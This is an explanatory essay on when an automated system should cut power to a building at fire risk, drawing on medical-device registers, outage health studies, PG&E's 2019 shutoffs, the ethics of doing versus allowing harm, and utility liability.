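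People can be on the list without being dependent in the sense of the example. According to a PG&E leaflet (2022), people can qualify because they need heating or cooling for a condition such as multiple sclerosis, and eligible devices include motorised wheelchairs. A charged wheelchair may last through a short outage that would endanger someone whose ventilator has no battery. California's wider category of "access and functional needs" is even less suitable as a measure of dependence, because it includes older people, those on low incomes and those with limited English. PG&E places about 32% of its residential customers in this category. If a designer treated 32 of the 100 people in the example as dependent, the threshold would be above 100% and the system would never cut power.

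*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* (Dominianni, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) reports on a telephone survey of 887 people. In 9% of households, someone relied on an electric medical device, and only 40% of respondents in those households said that the person was registered with a utility for outage warnings. The 40% figure is rough, because it comes from only 77 respondents and the survey's response rate was 12%. It still suggests that the lack of a register entry is weak evidence that nobody in a home depends on such a device.

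A register that misses most people can still be useful. In the invented example, suppose each dependent person has a 40% chance of being on the register, independently of the others, and the register never lists anyone who is absent. If five dependent people are inside, two or more names appear 66% of the time. No building in the example has two, three or four dependent people, so two names are enough to show that there are five. The system should therefore hold if it sees two or more names, and still cut if it sees one or none. Used this way, the register is worth 0.0068, or two-thirds of the value of full knowledge.

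A system that treated the register as an accurate count would hold only when it found three names, because two dependent people are too few to justify holding at a 10% risk. That would cut the register's value by about half, from 0.0068 to 0.0033. The 0.0068 figure also depends on people registering independently. If people in the same building tend to be all listed or all missing, the value falls to 0.0041.

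Some gaps in life-support records follow a pattern. *Keeping the power on to home medical devices*, a paper on Australia's records, suggests that people who borrow equipment for two or three days may not bother to apply. They may be newly home from hospital, with no experience of outages and no backup. Australian rules restrict companies from disconnecting the homes of registered life-support customers, so registration does far more than provide an extra warning. Borrowers who never registered don't get this protection.

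Britain's Priority Services Register reaches more of its target group. National Grid claims in *Our support reaches 3 million customers as vulnerability programme delivers record year* that 88% of eligible households in its area have signed up. But eligibility is broad. Tetbury Town Council's *The Priority Services Register* (2025) lists pensionable age as a qualifying condition, alongside disability, long-term illness and powered medical equipment. A healthy pensioner and a ventilator user can therefore both be on the register, and a system would need to know why each had joined.

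### Meters, sensors and telephone calls

Registers show where people live but not whether they are at home. Smart meters, which record electricity use at least hourly, can help show whether someone is in. Cooking and lighting usually mean someone is there, while a low, steady load suggests an empty home. But a home where someone is asleep beside a running oxygen concentrator also has a low, steady load. A program trained to spot empty homes could easily mistake the concentrator for a fridge or dehumidifier.

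Door counters and motion sensors have similar problems, and even a fairly accurate sensor may not justify a cut. Suppose the fire risk is 5% instead of 10%, so the system should cut power if the building is empty but hold if it has no information about occupancy. If a sensor that is right nine times in ten reports that the building is empty, the owners' probabilities still give a 21% chance that 100 people are inside and a 6% chance that five of them are dependent. That 6% chance is enough to make holding the better choice.

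More detailed data would improve the decision but reduce privacy. A database that combined medical needs with live occupancy would show who is ill and when their home is empty, which thieves and insurers might exploit. The decision requires much less information. At a 10% risk, it depends only on whether more than two people in the full building are medically dependent on power. Whoever keeps the register could answer yes or no without releasing names or diagnoses. This protects privacy less well in a house with one resident, where a yes reveals that person's condition.

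Asking people directly can reveal a visitor who depends on power but isn't on any register. Utilities focus this effort on customers they already know about. PG&E offers customers enrolled in Medical Baseline extra notifications before a shutoff, which may include more phone calls or a ring at the doorbell. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 shutoff for which the company began notifying customers two days ahead. It cut power to 4,256 customers, including 228 in Medical Baseline, and 11 customers received no notice.

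An unanswered call may mean that the building is empty, or that the person inside is asleep, deaf or unable to reach the telephone. Some of the people least able to answer are also among those most likely to need the power, so an unanswered call should lower the estimate of how many people depend on it only a little, if at all.

### Vulnerability indices

Where no data exist on individuals, planners can use statistics for an area. The 2025 model by Greenough and colleagues uses the Social Vulnerability Index, a US government measure of how hard a disaster would hit a community. For each transmission line, the researchers average the index over all the census tracts (small statistical districts) that the line crosses. They multiply this average by the probability that the line starts a fire and by the expected damage, such as acres burned. The operator must then keep the total for all energised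 lines below a chosen limit.

The index affects only the fire side of the comparison, so it raises L in the threshold formula and leaves C unchanged. Lost power costs $5,000 per megawatt-hour whether or not the person losing it uses a ventilator. For the building with five dependent people, doubling L would lower the threshold from 20.4% to 10.2%, barely above the estimated risk.

Including the index on the outage side as well would be fairer, but it is a poor substitute for data on medical devices. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* identifies US counties that had both high vulnerability scores and many outages of eight hours or more. Compared with other counties, they had more residents living in poverty, belonging to racial or ethnic minorities, or living in mobile homes. These are good reasons to expect hardship in an outage, but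 they do not show how many people need electricity to breathe properly. A tract-wide average also cannot distinguish a care home from a warehouse in the same tract.

The people at risk from a fire may also live far from those who would lose power, because a transmission line may cross one community and supply another many miles away. A planner can use the tracts under the line to estimate who might suffer from a fire near it, but would need the tracts that lose power to estimate the harm from an outage.

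### Missing data and empty buildings

Software can easily turn missing data into a zero. A door counter that has lost its connection may report no entries, and a search of a medical register for an unlisted address returns no names. If the system treats either result as evidence of an empty building, it will use a threshold of 2.2% instead of the 8.6% that applies when it has no information about who is there. At a 5% risk it would cut the power, calculating a net benefit of about 0.001 equivalent fatalities. Under the owners' probabilities, the cut would cause 0.013 more equivalent fatalities than leaving the power on.

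Combining a working people counter with an incomplete register can be even worse. If the counter shows 100 people and the register lists no names, the system concludes that nobody depends on the power and lowers its threshold to 0.2%. It would then cut power on almost any alarm, even though the people could be patients who moved in the day before. The data may also be most likely to fail when they are most needed, because the overheated wiring that triggers a fire warning could also disable sensors on the same circuit.

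Designers can avoid this by recording "none" and "unknown" as different values. A zero should count as "none" only if the source was working and would normally have found the people in question. Otherwise the system should return to its probabilities from before the check, adjusted for whatever a blank result normally means. In the example with the 40% register, finding no names lowers the chance of five dependent people from 20% to about 3%. If the register never responded, the chance stays at 20%.

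## How much harm does a mistaken power cut do?

In the invented example, the harm from a cut is 0.02 equivalent fatalities for each dependent person, the same as a 1 in 50 chance of death. In the hardest case, with 100 people inside, five of them dependent, and a 10% chance of fire, leaving the power on is better only if the harm to each dependent person exceeds about 0.0097, or roughly a 1 in 100 chance of death. Evidence about the real figure comes mainly from hospital records of California's planned shutoffs and from death counts in unplanned blackouts.

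### Hospital visits during planned shutoffs

Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*, studied emergency department visits and unplanned hospital admissions among California adults from 2013 to 2019. (PM2.5 is the fine particulate matter in smoke.) They knew of no earlier study of how planned shutoffs affect hospital use.

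The study uses a case-crossover design, which compares each patient with the same patient on other days. If someone went to hospital with breathing trouble on a Monday in October, the researchers checked for shutoffs in that person's zip code on that day and on the other Mondays of the month. If shutoffs did no harm, they would be about as common on the days patients went to hospital as on the comparison days. Smoking habits and chronic illness change little within a month, so they cannot explain a difference. The researchers also adjusted for each day's maximum temperature.

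The data include 11,293 zip code-days with a shutoff, each representing one zip code affected for one day. A shutoff counted as severe if more than 593 customers in the zip code lost power, and most shutoffs were severe. The table gives odds ratios for a hospital visit on the day of a severe shutoff, compared with a day that had neither a shutoff nor wildfire smoke. An odds ratio of 1.06 means the odds of a visit were 6% higher. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and "with smoke" means an extra 10 micrograms of wildfire particles per cubic metre of air.

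| Reason for visit | Severe shutoff | Severe shutoff with smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Any respiratory illness | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 1.16 (1.10 to 1.22) |
| COPD | 1.29 (1.15 to 1.44) | 1.37 (1.19 to 1.58) |
| Cardiovascular illness | No association | No association |
| Psychiatric illness | No association | No association |

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting narrowing of the airways. More than 10% of people with COPD rely on long-term oxygen therapy, which makes them the group most like the dependent people in the example.

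A 6% rise is small in absolute terms. The 6.7 million respiratory visits in the study average about 1.7 per zip code per day, so at that rate the rise would add about one extra visit for every ten zip codes that lost power for a day. COPD accounts for only 8% of respiratory visits but, by the same calculation, more than a third of the extra ones.

Smoke and shutoffs together were worse than their separate effects would suggest. Smoke alone raised the odds of a respiratory visit by 1%. Multiplying that odds ratio of 1.01 by the 1.06 for shutoffs alone gives 1.07, but the researchers found 1.16. People without power cannot run air filters, and some may travel through the smoke to find electricity. The invented example simply adds the losses from the cut and the fire, so it may understate the harm when a cut fails to prevent a fire. At a 10% risk, doubling the loss in that outcome would not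 change any of the example's decisions, because the outcome has only a 1% chance of happening.

Several limits make the 6% hard to apply to one building:

- The researchers knew which zip codes had a shutoff but not which patients lost power. If only a quarter of a zip code's residents were cut off and all the extra visits came from them, their own odds would have risen by about 24%.
- Shutoffs happen on dry, windy days. Wind also stirs up dust and pollen, and the researchers adjusted only for temperature and smoke.
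- The abstract describes the effect on respiratory visits over four days as similar to the same-day effect, but the results section reports no rise over that period. For COPD there was a smaller rise, with an odds ratio of 1.14.
- Hospital use is not the same as harm. The study leaves out children and people who died outside hospital, and a shutoff may delay a visit as well as cause one.

Smaller shutoffs showed no association with hospital visits. Large outages may do more harm because they also close pharmacies and clinics. If so, cutting power to a single building would do less harm. But fewer residents lost power in the zip codes with smaller shutoffs, so the same effect on each person would have been harder to detect.

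The study also compares shutoff days with ordinary days, but the alternative to a shutoff may be a fire. *Beneath the smoke* (Benmarhnia, Errett and Casey, 2025) cites 85 direct deaths from California's Camp Fire of 2018 and an estimate that smoke from that year's wildfires may have caused as many as 12,000 premature deaths over several years. A shutoff that raises hospital visits by 6% can still be safer than leaving the power on.

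### Deaths in unplanned blackouts

Studies of blackouts usually estimate excess deaths, meaning how many more people died than records from other periods would predict. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimates them for the New York blackout of 14–15 August 2003, using data from 1987 to 2005 and allowing for weather and seasonal trends. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) does the same for the roughly ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, using models based on deaths from 2010 to 2024.

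Other researchers compare places that lost power with places that kept it. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* compares districts around Tokyo this way after a 2019 typhoon, and *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* does the same for Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. In *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) followed 45,439 long-stay residents in Texas through the freeze of February 2021.

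| Outage | Estimated change in deaths (95% range) |
|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | Accidental deaths +122% (28% to 287%), other deaths +25% (12% to 41%), about 90 deaths in all |
| Spain, 2025 | +167 deaths over three days (28 to 300) |
| Portugal, 2025 | +6 deaths over three days (−65 to 73) |
| Tokyo area, 2019 | +11% over the first three days (2% to 22%) |
| Florida nursing homes | Odds of death within seven days +24% (5% to 47%) |
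| Texas nursing homes, 2021 | Weekly death rate +0.13 percentage points after loss of power or water (0.03 to 0.23) |

The official count for Spain was seven deaths, so nobody had linked most of the 167 deaths to the blackout. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimates a similar total of 147 over the three days. Over the whole week, however, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess (72 deaths, range −202 to 319). Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. That was probably not the main explanation for the deaths in New York, where the risk of death stayed high for the rest of the month.

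The Texas figures are easy to misuse. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, but some of those people would have died from cold or other causes even with the power on. Downer and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths in nursing homes that lost only power, and a rise of 0.60 percentage points (0.04 to 1.16) in homes that lost both power and water. They compared the second to fifth weeks after the storm with the four weeks before it, so the estimate excludes anyone who died during the outage or in the week after it. The homes did not report how long their outages lasted.

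None of these events closely resembles a short planned cut. New York was in a heatwave, Texas was freezing, and Florida and Tokyo had just been through storms. Heat, cold and storms kill people even when the power stays on. Spain had mild weather, which may help explain its smaller increase. A blackout across a city or country also disrupts hospitals and transport, while a cut to one building leaves neighbours with power and ambulances running.

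The harm also depends on how much warning people get. A utility that announces a shutoff two days ahead gives people time to charge batteries or stay with relatives. An automated system that reacts to a fire risk within the next hour can give almost no warning, so in this respect its cuts are more like unplanned blackouts than public safety power shutoffs.

The New York deaths allow a rough check on the example's figure of 0.02. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment. The city has about three million households, so at least 230,000 people use such equipment. Even if all 90 excess deaths had been among them, their average risk of death would have been about 1 in 2,500, or 0.0004. That is a fiftieth of the example's figure, though it leaves out injuries.

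A loss of 0.02 therefore fits only a small minority of device users, such as those who have no battery and cannot reach help. If a group of 100 people includes five average device users, with a loss of 0.0004 each, the threshold probability would be 0.6%. If the five have no backup, and a loss of 0.02 each, it would be 20.4%. A system that counts every piece of medical equipment as a dependent person will therefore leave the power on far too often. Applying the average risk to everybody would make it cut off the few people who cannot cope.

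### What stops working, and when

Some of the danger is immediate. Ventilators without batteries stop, and so do lifts. Traffic signals go dark if the cut covers a wide enough area; in 2003, all 11,600 in New York failed, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*. People may fall on unlit stairs, especially if they are leaving a building because of a fire warning.

Batteries protect most other device users for a few hours. Wilner and colleagues write that oxygen concentrators often have 3 to 4 hours of battery life and that backup batteries for home medical equipment generally last less than 12 hours. When the batteries run out, some users go to hospital. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found that emergency calls for breathing and heart problems increased in New York, and they attributed hospital visits to failed respiratory devices.

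Telephones may fail at about the same time as the power. A home telephone that runs through an internet router stops with the router unless it has a battery, and mobile phones eventually run out of charge. This makes it harder for someone to call an ambulance and for the system or its owners to find out whether anyone needs the power back. A call before the cut is more likely to reach people than one an hour later.

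Heat, cold and thirst take longer to cause harm, and how long depends on the weather and the building. In a tall building that pumps its water, the upper floors may have water until the roof tank is empty. Indoor temperatures drift towards those outside, which may be harmless in April and deadly in a heatwave. Medicines that need refrigeration begin to spoil. Some harm also comes from the ways people cope. A cut meant to prevent an electrical fire can lead someone to light candles in the same building. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that carbon monoxide from heaters or generators, and fires from candles or improvised cooking and heating, accounted for four of the eight official deaths in the 2025 blackout.

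These routes may also combine. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, lists possible reasons for the extra deaths in New York, including the effort of climbing stairs when lifts had stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. A register of medical devices would not show these risks, because a frail person on the tenth floor, for example, may be at risk without owning any medical equipment.

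### How long the power stays off

A system can cut power in a moment, but someone usually has to look for damage before it is safe to turn the power back on. If wind has brought a line down, switching it back on could start the fire that the cut was meant to prevent. After the shutoff of 9–12 October 2019, crews had to check nearly 27,500 miles of Pacific Gas and Electric's lines, according to PG&E's *15 Things You Need to Know*.

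Later that month two windstorms hit northern California. According to the *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021), which the wildfire-modelling company Technosylva wrote for the state regulator, the first storm lasted about 36 hours in some areas and the second about 24. Crews had only about 12 hours of daylight between them to inspect and restore lines. Some customers got their power back briefly before losing it again, and others had none throughout. The average outage lasted about 55 hours, many times the battery life of an oxygen concentrator.

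Restoration time can matter as much as the number of dependent people. Suppose the five dependent people in the invented example all had batteries that lasted four hours, and came to harm only when those ran out. A one-hour cut would then cause 0.001 equivalent fatalities, which would lower the threshold to 0.2%. If an electrician could not inspect the wiring for six hours, the batteries would run out and the threshold would return to 20.4%. The system should therefore base its decision on how long people will be without power, including the wait for an inspection, even if the danger lasts only an hour.

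Wilner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of a shutoff and hospital visits, which seems to contradict this. But nearly all the shutoffs in their study lasted more than 8 hours, and half lasted more than 86. By then most concentrator batteries would have run out, and people who needed hospital care as a result might already have gone. With so few short shutoffs to compare, we can learn little from the result about whether a two-hour cut is safer than an eight-hour one.

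### Counting false positives

Nobody can count false positives directly, because a cut that prevented a fire can't be told apart from one that was never needed. The best partial substitute is to count damage on lines that were off at the time, such as a branch lying across two bare wires. For the shutoff of 9 October 2019, PG&E's *Final Update for 10/9 PSPS Event* (2019) gives a final count of 116 damaged or hazardous places. The count for the storms at the end of the month rose as inspections continued. PG&E's *PSPS Update* reported at least 156 cases on 1 November, with hundreds more to verify, and Technosylva later used a count of 441.

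The earlier shutoff disconnected about 729,000 customers, or 6,300 for each damage site. The later one disconnected about 941,000, or 2,100 for each damage site. On this measure, the later shutoff was about three times better targeted. The comparison is rough, because stronger wind causes more damage wherever the utility draws the shutoff boundary, and inspectors may not have counted damage the same way both times.

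To estimate what fires would have followed without the shutoff, Technosylva simulated a fire at each of the 422 damage sites inside the shutoff areas. It ran each simulation about 100 times with different wind and moisture, letting the fire burn for 24 hours. Together, the simulated fires burned about 3 million acres and reached 257,570 buildings and 421,271 people. PG&E has since cited these results as evidence that the shutoff prevented fires of that size.

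They do not show that, for several reasons:

- The simulations assume that every damage site likely to cause sparks would have started a fire. PG&E's own staff judged which sites those were.
- They leave out firefighting, and for some sites the analysts moved the start of the fire to the hours with the worst weather.
- The totals are simple sums of all 422 fires. Some of the fires overlap, so the same buildings can count more than once.

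The regulator did not check the findings and said that publishing the report was not an endorsement. Technosylva says the analysis leaves out the harm the shutoff caused.

The number of fires the shutoff prevented depends mostly on how often such damage would have started a fire, which nobody has measured well. If it were one time in ten, the shutoff would have prevented about 42 fires, or one for every 22,000 customers who lost power. If it were one in a hundred, it would have prevented about four, or one for every 220,000. A damage count can also miss fires that a shutoff prevented, because wires that swing together in the wind may throw sparks when live but leave no mark when the power is off.

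The answer also depends on what counts as one cut. If a shutoff of 941,000 customers prevented a single fire, it was a true positive when counted as one decision. But it covered many separate circuits, and most of the people on them lost power without any benefit to their own district. In the simulations, 115 of the 422 fires reached fewer than 100 people each, and Technosylva suggests that shutting off power to some of those areas may not be worthwhile. Counting false positives circuit by circuit would help a utility decide which circuits to shut off next time.

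Leaving the power on in some cases and counting the fires would give better evidence. This would add the least expected loss near the threshold, where cutting the power and leaving it on have almost the same expected loss. In a full building with one dependent person, that means alarms with a fire risk of about 4%. The experiment would still need hundreds of alarms to record more than a few fires, and the people inside might reasonably object to being part of it.

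### The October 2019 penalty

Regulators have found it easier to judge how a utility carries out a shutoff than whether the shutoff was necessary. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021) set a $106 million penalty for the autumn 2019 shutoffs. The company's website was down or unusable for most of the first shutoff, and its outage maps were inaccurate. The company also failed to warn tens of thousands of customers, including some enrolled in the Medical Baseline program.

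| Shutoff in 2019 | Customers affected | Customers not warned | Medical Baseline customers not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 October | 729,000 | 23,000 | 500 |
| 23–25 October | 177,000 | 1,900 | 15 |
| 26 October–1 November | 941,000 | 28,600 | 700 |

The company had already given customers $86 million in bill credits, which the decision subtracted from the penalty. Shareholders would pay the remaining $20 million, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Holds PG&E Accountable for Flawed Implementation of Fall 2019 PSPS Events* (2021). That included $6.4 million for credits to Medical Baseline customers and $1.4 million for a programme that supplies backup batteries. The penalty was for poor warnings and information, so it isn't evidence that the shutoffs themselves were mistaken. But the missed warnings made the shutoffs more dangerous, because people who didn't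 expect an outage may not have charged their batteries.

### Lost trust

Repeated needless cuts also make people less willing to accept the next one. *PG&E failed to notify 23,000 of blackouts* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that the company defended the 9 October shutoff as the right decision but called its scope "unsustainable in the long term". Governor Gavin Newsom wanted regulators to penalise utilities aggressively for relying too much on shutoffs. These reactions show the political backlash to a large shutoff, but they don't show whether customers took later warnings less seriously.

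In a single building, a caretaker who has seen the system cut the power several times, with no fire and no defect found, may lose trust in it and disconnect it. Suppose the full building with one dependent person would have five more alarms at a 10% risk. Each cut has an expected benefit of 0.0285 equivalent fatalities, so disconnecting the system would lose about 0.14. If every cut had a 5% chance of leading the caretaker to disconnect the system, the expected harm of a cut would rise from 0.021 to about 0.028, and the risk threshold for cutting power would rise from 4.2% to 5.7%.

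That is a reason to avoid marginal cuts and to tell people what the inspection found, including when it found nothing. It is a weaker reason to leave the power on when the risk is well above the threshold. Utilities can also err by leaving the power on. Wilner and colleagues point out that there was no shutoff before the Dixie Fire or the deadly Eaton Fire. PG&E's lines caused the Dixie Fire, the second largest in California's history, and Southern California Edison's equipment is the suspected cause of the Eaton Fire.

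## Is causing harm by cutting worse than allowing it by waiting?

The threshold formula treats a death caused by a power cut and a death in a fire as equally bad. Many philosophers think it is harder to justify harming someone than failing to save someone from an equal harm. If cutting the power counts as harming people, and leaving it on counts only as failing to save them, the fire risk needed to justify a cut should be higher than the formula's threshold.

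### Doing and allowing harm

Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) describes a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. Foot thought making the gas would be wrong, even though nobody wants the sixth patient to die. Yet if a scarce drug could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, she thought the five should get it. She explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is normally stronger than the duty to help them. Making the gas would injure one patient to help five, while sharing out the drug only involves choosing whom to help.

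Warren Quinn defended a similar view in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (1989). He argued that people's bodies and lives are not their own if others may harm them whenever doing so would produce a better outcome overall.

James Rachels argued against the distinction between causing and allowing harm in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) by comparing two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men acted equally badly, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Shelly Kagan, who also rejects the distinction, pointed out in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a difference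 that doesn't matter in one pair of cases may still matter in others.

Jonathan Bennett's criticism in *The Act Itself* (1995) applies more directly to machines. On his analysis, people make something happen if most of the other ways they could have moved would have avoided it, and allow it if most would not. He saw no moral importance in that difference. An engineer can build a relay that needs a signal to cut the power, or one that needs a constant signal to keep it on. With the second kind, the controller cuts the power by doing nothing, but the death of someone who depends on that power is no less serious. A defensible distinction between causing and allowing harm therefore cannot rest on whether the controller sends a signal.

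### Whether leaving the power on is only allowing

A cut that stops a ventilator looks much like Foot's gas example. But Foot also described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer towards one person or towards five. She thought he should steer towards the one, because he will kill somebody either way, so his duty not to injure the one conflicts with his duty not to injure the five.

A utility with a dangerous live line is in a position like the driver's. Quinn's definition supports the comparison, because he counted some failures to stop a machine as doing harm. In his example, a passenger on a train that runs by itself could brake for a person trapped on the track, but lets the train continue because it is going to rescue five others. Quinn classed this with actively killing, since the passenger wants the train to make the movement that kills the person. A utility likewise leaves a line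 on because it wants the current to flow, and that current may start a fire.

The cut may not be a clear case of doing harm either. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan argued that it can matter who provided the protection that someone removes. A person who stops giving aid that still depends on their effort may only be letting someone die, while an intruder who switches off a patient's ventilator kills. A utility has only a weak claim to be merely withdrawing aid, because customers pay for the supply, organise their lives around it and usually have no other. A monitoring company that opens a switch has an even weaker claim, because it interrupts electricity that somebody else provides.

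The monitoring company did not create the fire risk, but it has a stronger duty to act than a bystander does. Its clients hired it to prevent fires and may have given up other precautions, such as a night watchman. A lifeguard has a similar duty to swimmers, but may not drown one to reach two others.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that governments cannot rely on the distinction between causing and allowing harm, because they always choose between policies that lead to different deaths. Their argument could also apply to a designer, whose choice of threshold determines how often both kinds of error happen. But a hospital that adopted a written policy of making Foot's gas would also be choosing between policies, and most people who object to making the gas would object to the policy too.

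The case for treating the two harms differently is therefore weak for a utility's own lines, but stronger for an outside company that monitors someone else's wiring.

### A weight on harm caused

The formula can include this view as a weight, k, on the harm that a cut causes:

p* = k × C / (e × L)

If k is 1, harm caused and harm allowed count equally. If k is 2, a cut must prevent twice as much expected harm as it causes. If leaving the power on also counts as doing harm, L gets the same weight, and the two weights cancel out.

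The last column of the table uses the owners' probabilities for the three occupancies.

| | Empty | 100 people, 1 dependent | 100 people, 5 dependent | Occupancy unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with k = 1 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Threshold with k = 2 | 4.4% | 8.5% | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| Highest k that justifies a cut at 10% risk | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

With one dependent person, the cut stops being justified once k, the weight given to harm caused relative to harm allowed, exceeds about 2.4. When the system does not know who is inside, a weight of 1.2 is enough to rule out the cut. Someone who gives even slightly more weight to harm caused should therefore want the system to find out who is inside before it cuts power.

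Neither Foot nor Quinn proposed a number, and a single multiplier simplifies their views. They might not give spoiled food extra weight. Applying k only to injuries leaves the threshold for the empty building at 2.2% and hardly changes the limit of 2.4 for the building with one dependent person.

Consequentialists, who judge choices by their results, would keep k at 1. If the owners set it at 3, the threshold with one dependent person rises to 12.7%, so the system leaves the power on at a 10% risk. Over a hundred such alarms, the expected loss from leaving it on is 5.5 equivalent fatalities, compared with 2.65 from cutting each time. The people who die in the extra fires lose as much as anyone a cut would have killed.

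Consequentialists can also explain why the distinction seems right. In everyday life, the harm people do is usually more certain than the harm they fail to prevent, so caution about acting is a useful habit. The formula already includes those probabilities, and adding k may count them twice. But the habit can mislead people. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would refuse a vaccine for a child even if it were less likely to kill than the disease.

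Quinn's defenders would accept the arithmetic and still object. They hold that a person who depends on the power has a claim not to be harmed for other people's benefit, and that a better overall outcome does not cancel that claim. The disagreement is about whether such claims exist, so better data on fires and outages would not resolve it.

### Why "take precautions" does not decide the case

The precautionary principle does not avoid this argument, because it supports both cutting the power and leaving it on. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A fire and a death caused by a stopped ventilator are both serious and irreversible.

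Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) accepts modest versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio wording, but argues that a strong version, which demands action against any possible serious harm, forbids every option, including doing nothing. According to Sunstein, people think the strong version guides them because they notice some risks and overlook others. When the decision is whether to cut power, for example, people can picture a burning building more easily than an oxygen concentrator that has stopped in someone's home.

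The best defence of the precautionary principle limits where it applies. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) recommends avoiding the worst outcome when reliable probabilities are missing, the safer option gives up little that people care about, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. A suspect circuit that powers only a sign comes close to meeting these conditions, even if the fire risk is very uncertain. The full building does not meet them, because people could die whether the system cuts the power or leaves it on.

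Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds that a precaution must pass the same test as the danger it is meant to prevent. This removes the contradiction that Sunstein found, but the result depends on the test. In the building with one dependent person, consider two possible limits:

- No option may cause more than 0.03 expected deaths in total. Holding fails, with 0.05, and cutting passes, with 0.025.
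- No option may give any one person more than a 1% chance of death. Cutting fails, because the dependent person faces about 2%. Holding passes, because everyone faces 0.05%.

Both limits are cautious, but they lead to opposite decisions because one applies to the total danger to everyone and the other to the danger to whoever is most exposed.

### Consent, notice and authority

Cutting power in that building lowers each person's chance of dying in a fire by 0.045 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,200. It raises the dependent person's chance of death by 2 percentage points. The dependent person therefore bears nearly all of the cut's danger and has a reason to refuse it, while everyone else has a reason to accept it.

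Suppose instead that the residents were choosing a rule before any of them knew who would need the power. If one in a hundred will need it, the cut adds 0.02 points to each person's expected risk and removes 0.045, so all of them have reason to agree. If five in a hundred will, it adds 0.1 points, more than it removes, and they have reason to refuse. This is a good argument for choosing a threshold before anyone's circumstances are known, but it is weaker when applied to someone who already uses an oxygen concentrator and never agreed to any rule.

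Real consent is possible in a single building. An owner could explain the system to residents who depend on power and offer them backup batteries, which would also reduce the harm of a cut. A clause deep in a lease is much weaker evidence of consent, and visitors will not have signed it. Notice is not consent, because people who are warned still cannot refuse the cut.

Public bodies often impose risks without everyone's consent, and their authority then depends on law and accountability. Justice Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, describes how California's utilities got the authority to shut off power in an emergency. The state's regulator inferred it from their legal duty to run the grid safely. The regulator still rejected San Diego Gas & Electric's proposed shutoff programme in 2009, reminding the company that any proposal must weigh the burdens on customers. It issued guidelines for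 that company in 2012 and extended shutoff rules to the other investor-owned electric utilities in 2018. Customers can complain to the regulator, ask it to stop a practice, and help make its rules.

*Wildfire Policy for Electric Utilities* (Haghighat Manesh, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper by PG&E staff, adds that utilities must show they considered alternatives and must assess the effects on public safety and equity. A landlord or software company that installs an automatic switch has not gone through this process. A landlord who owns the wiring has some control over it, but ownership alone does not give them authority to endanger a tenant.

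### Liability for cutting

*Gantner* arose from PG&E's shutoffs in autumn 2019. Anthony Gantner sought $2.5 billion for customers who had lost food, running water, phone service and business. He claimed that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its grid for decades. He did not claim that they were unnecessary or broke the regulator's rules.

The California Supreme Court unanimously held in November 2023 that state law barred the suit, because it would interfere with the regulator's supervision of shutoffs. Liu wrote that damages would make utilities more likely to consider their own liability when deciding whether to cut power, whereas the regulator wanted them to consider public safety.

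The court left open whether customers can sue a utility that negligently breaks the rules when it decides on a shutoff or carries one out. It also did not decide whether PG&E's terms of service protect the company from liability. Those terms let PG&E cut power when, in its "sole opinion", safety requires it.

The regulator can punish a utility, as it did over the 2019 shutoffs, but cannot award damages to customers. In a separate review, it found that PG&E had failed to identify the safety risks of those shutoffs or weigh them against the benefits, which means the company had left out much of C in the formula. Liu acknowledged that some people hurt by shutoffs may not be compensated, and wrote that this was a matter for the legislature.

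Gantner's claim also implies that someone can be right to cut power and still be partly to blame for the cut. If a landlord lets wiring decay until it overheats, cutting the power may be the best choice left, but the landlord may still owe something to the people the cut hurts.

### Liability for the 2020 Oregon fires

The utility PacifiCorp left its lines on during a severe windstorm in Oregon over the Labor Day weekend of 2020. In 2023 a jury found it liable for negligence, gross negligence, nuisance and trespass over four fires. The Associated Press' *Oregon appellate ruling in PacifiCorp case could jeopardize $1 billion* (2026) describes the verdict as a finding that the company negligently failed to cut power despite warnings from top fire officials.

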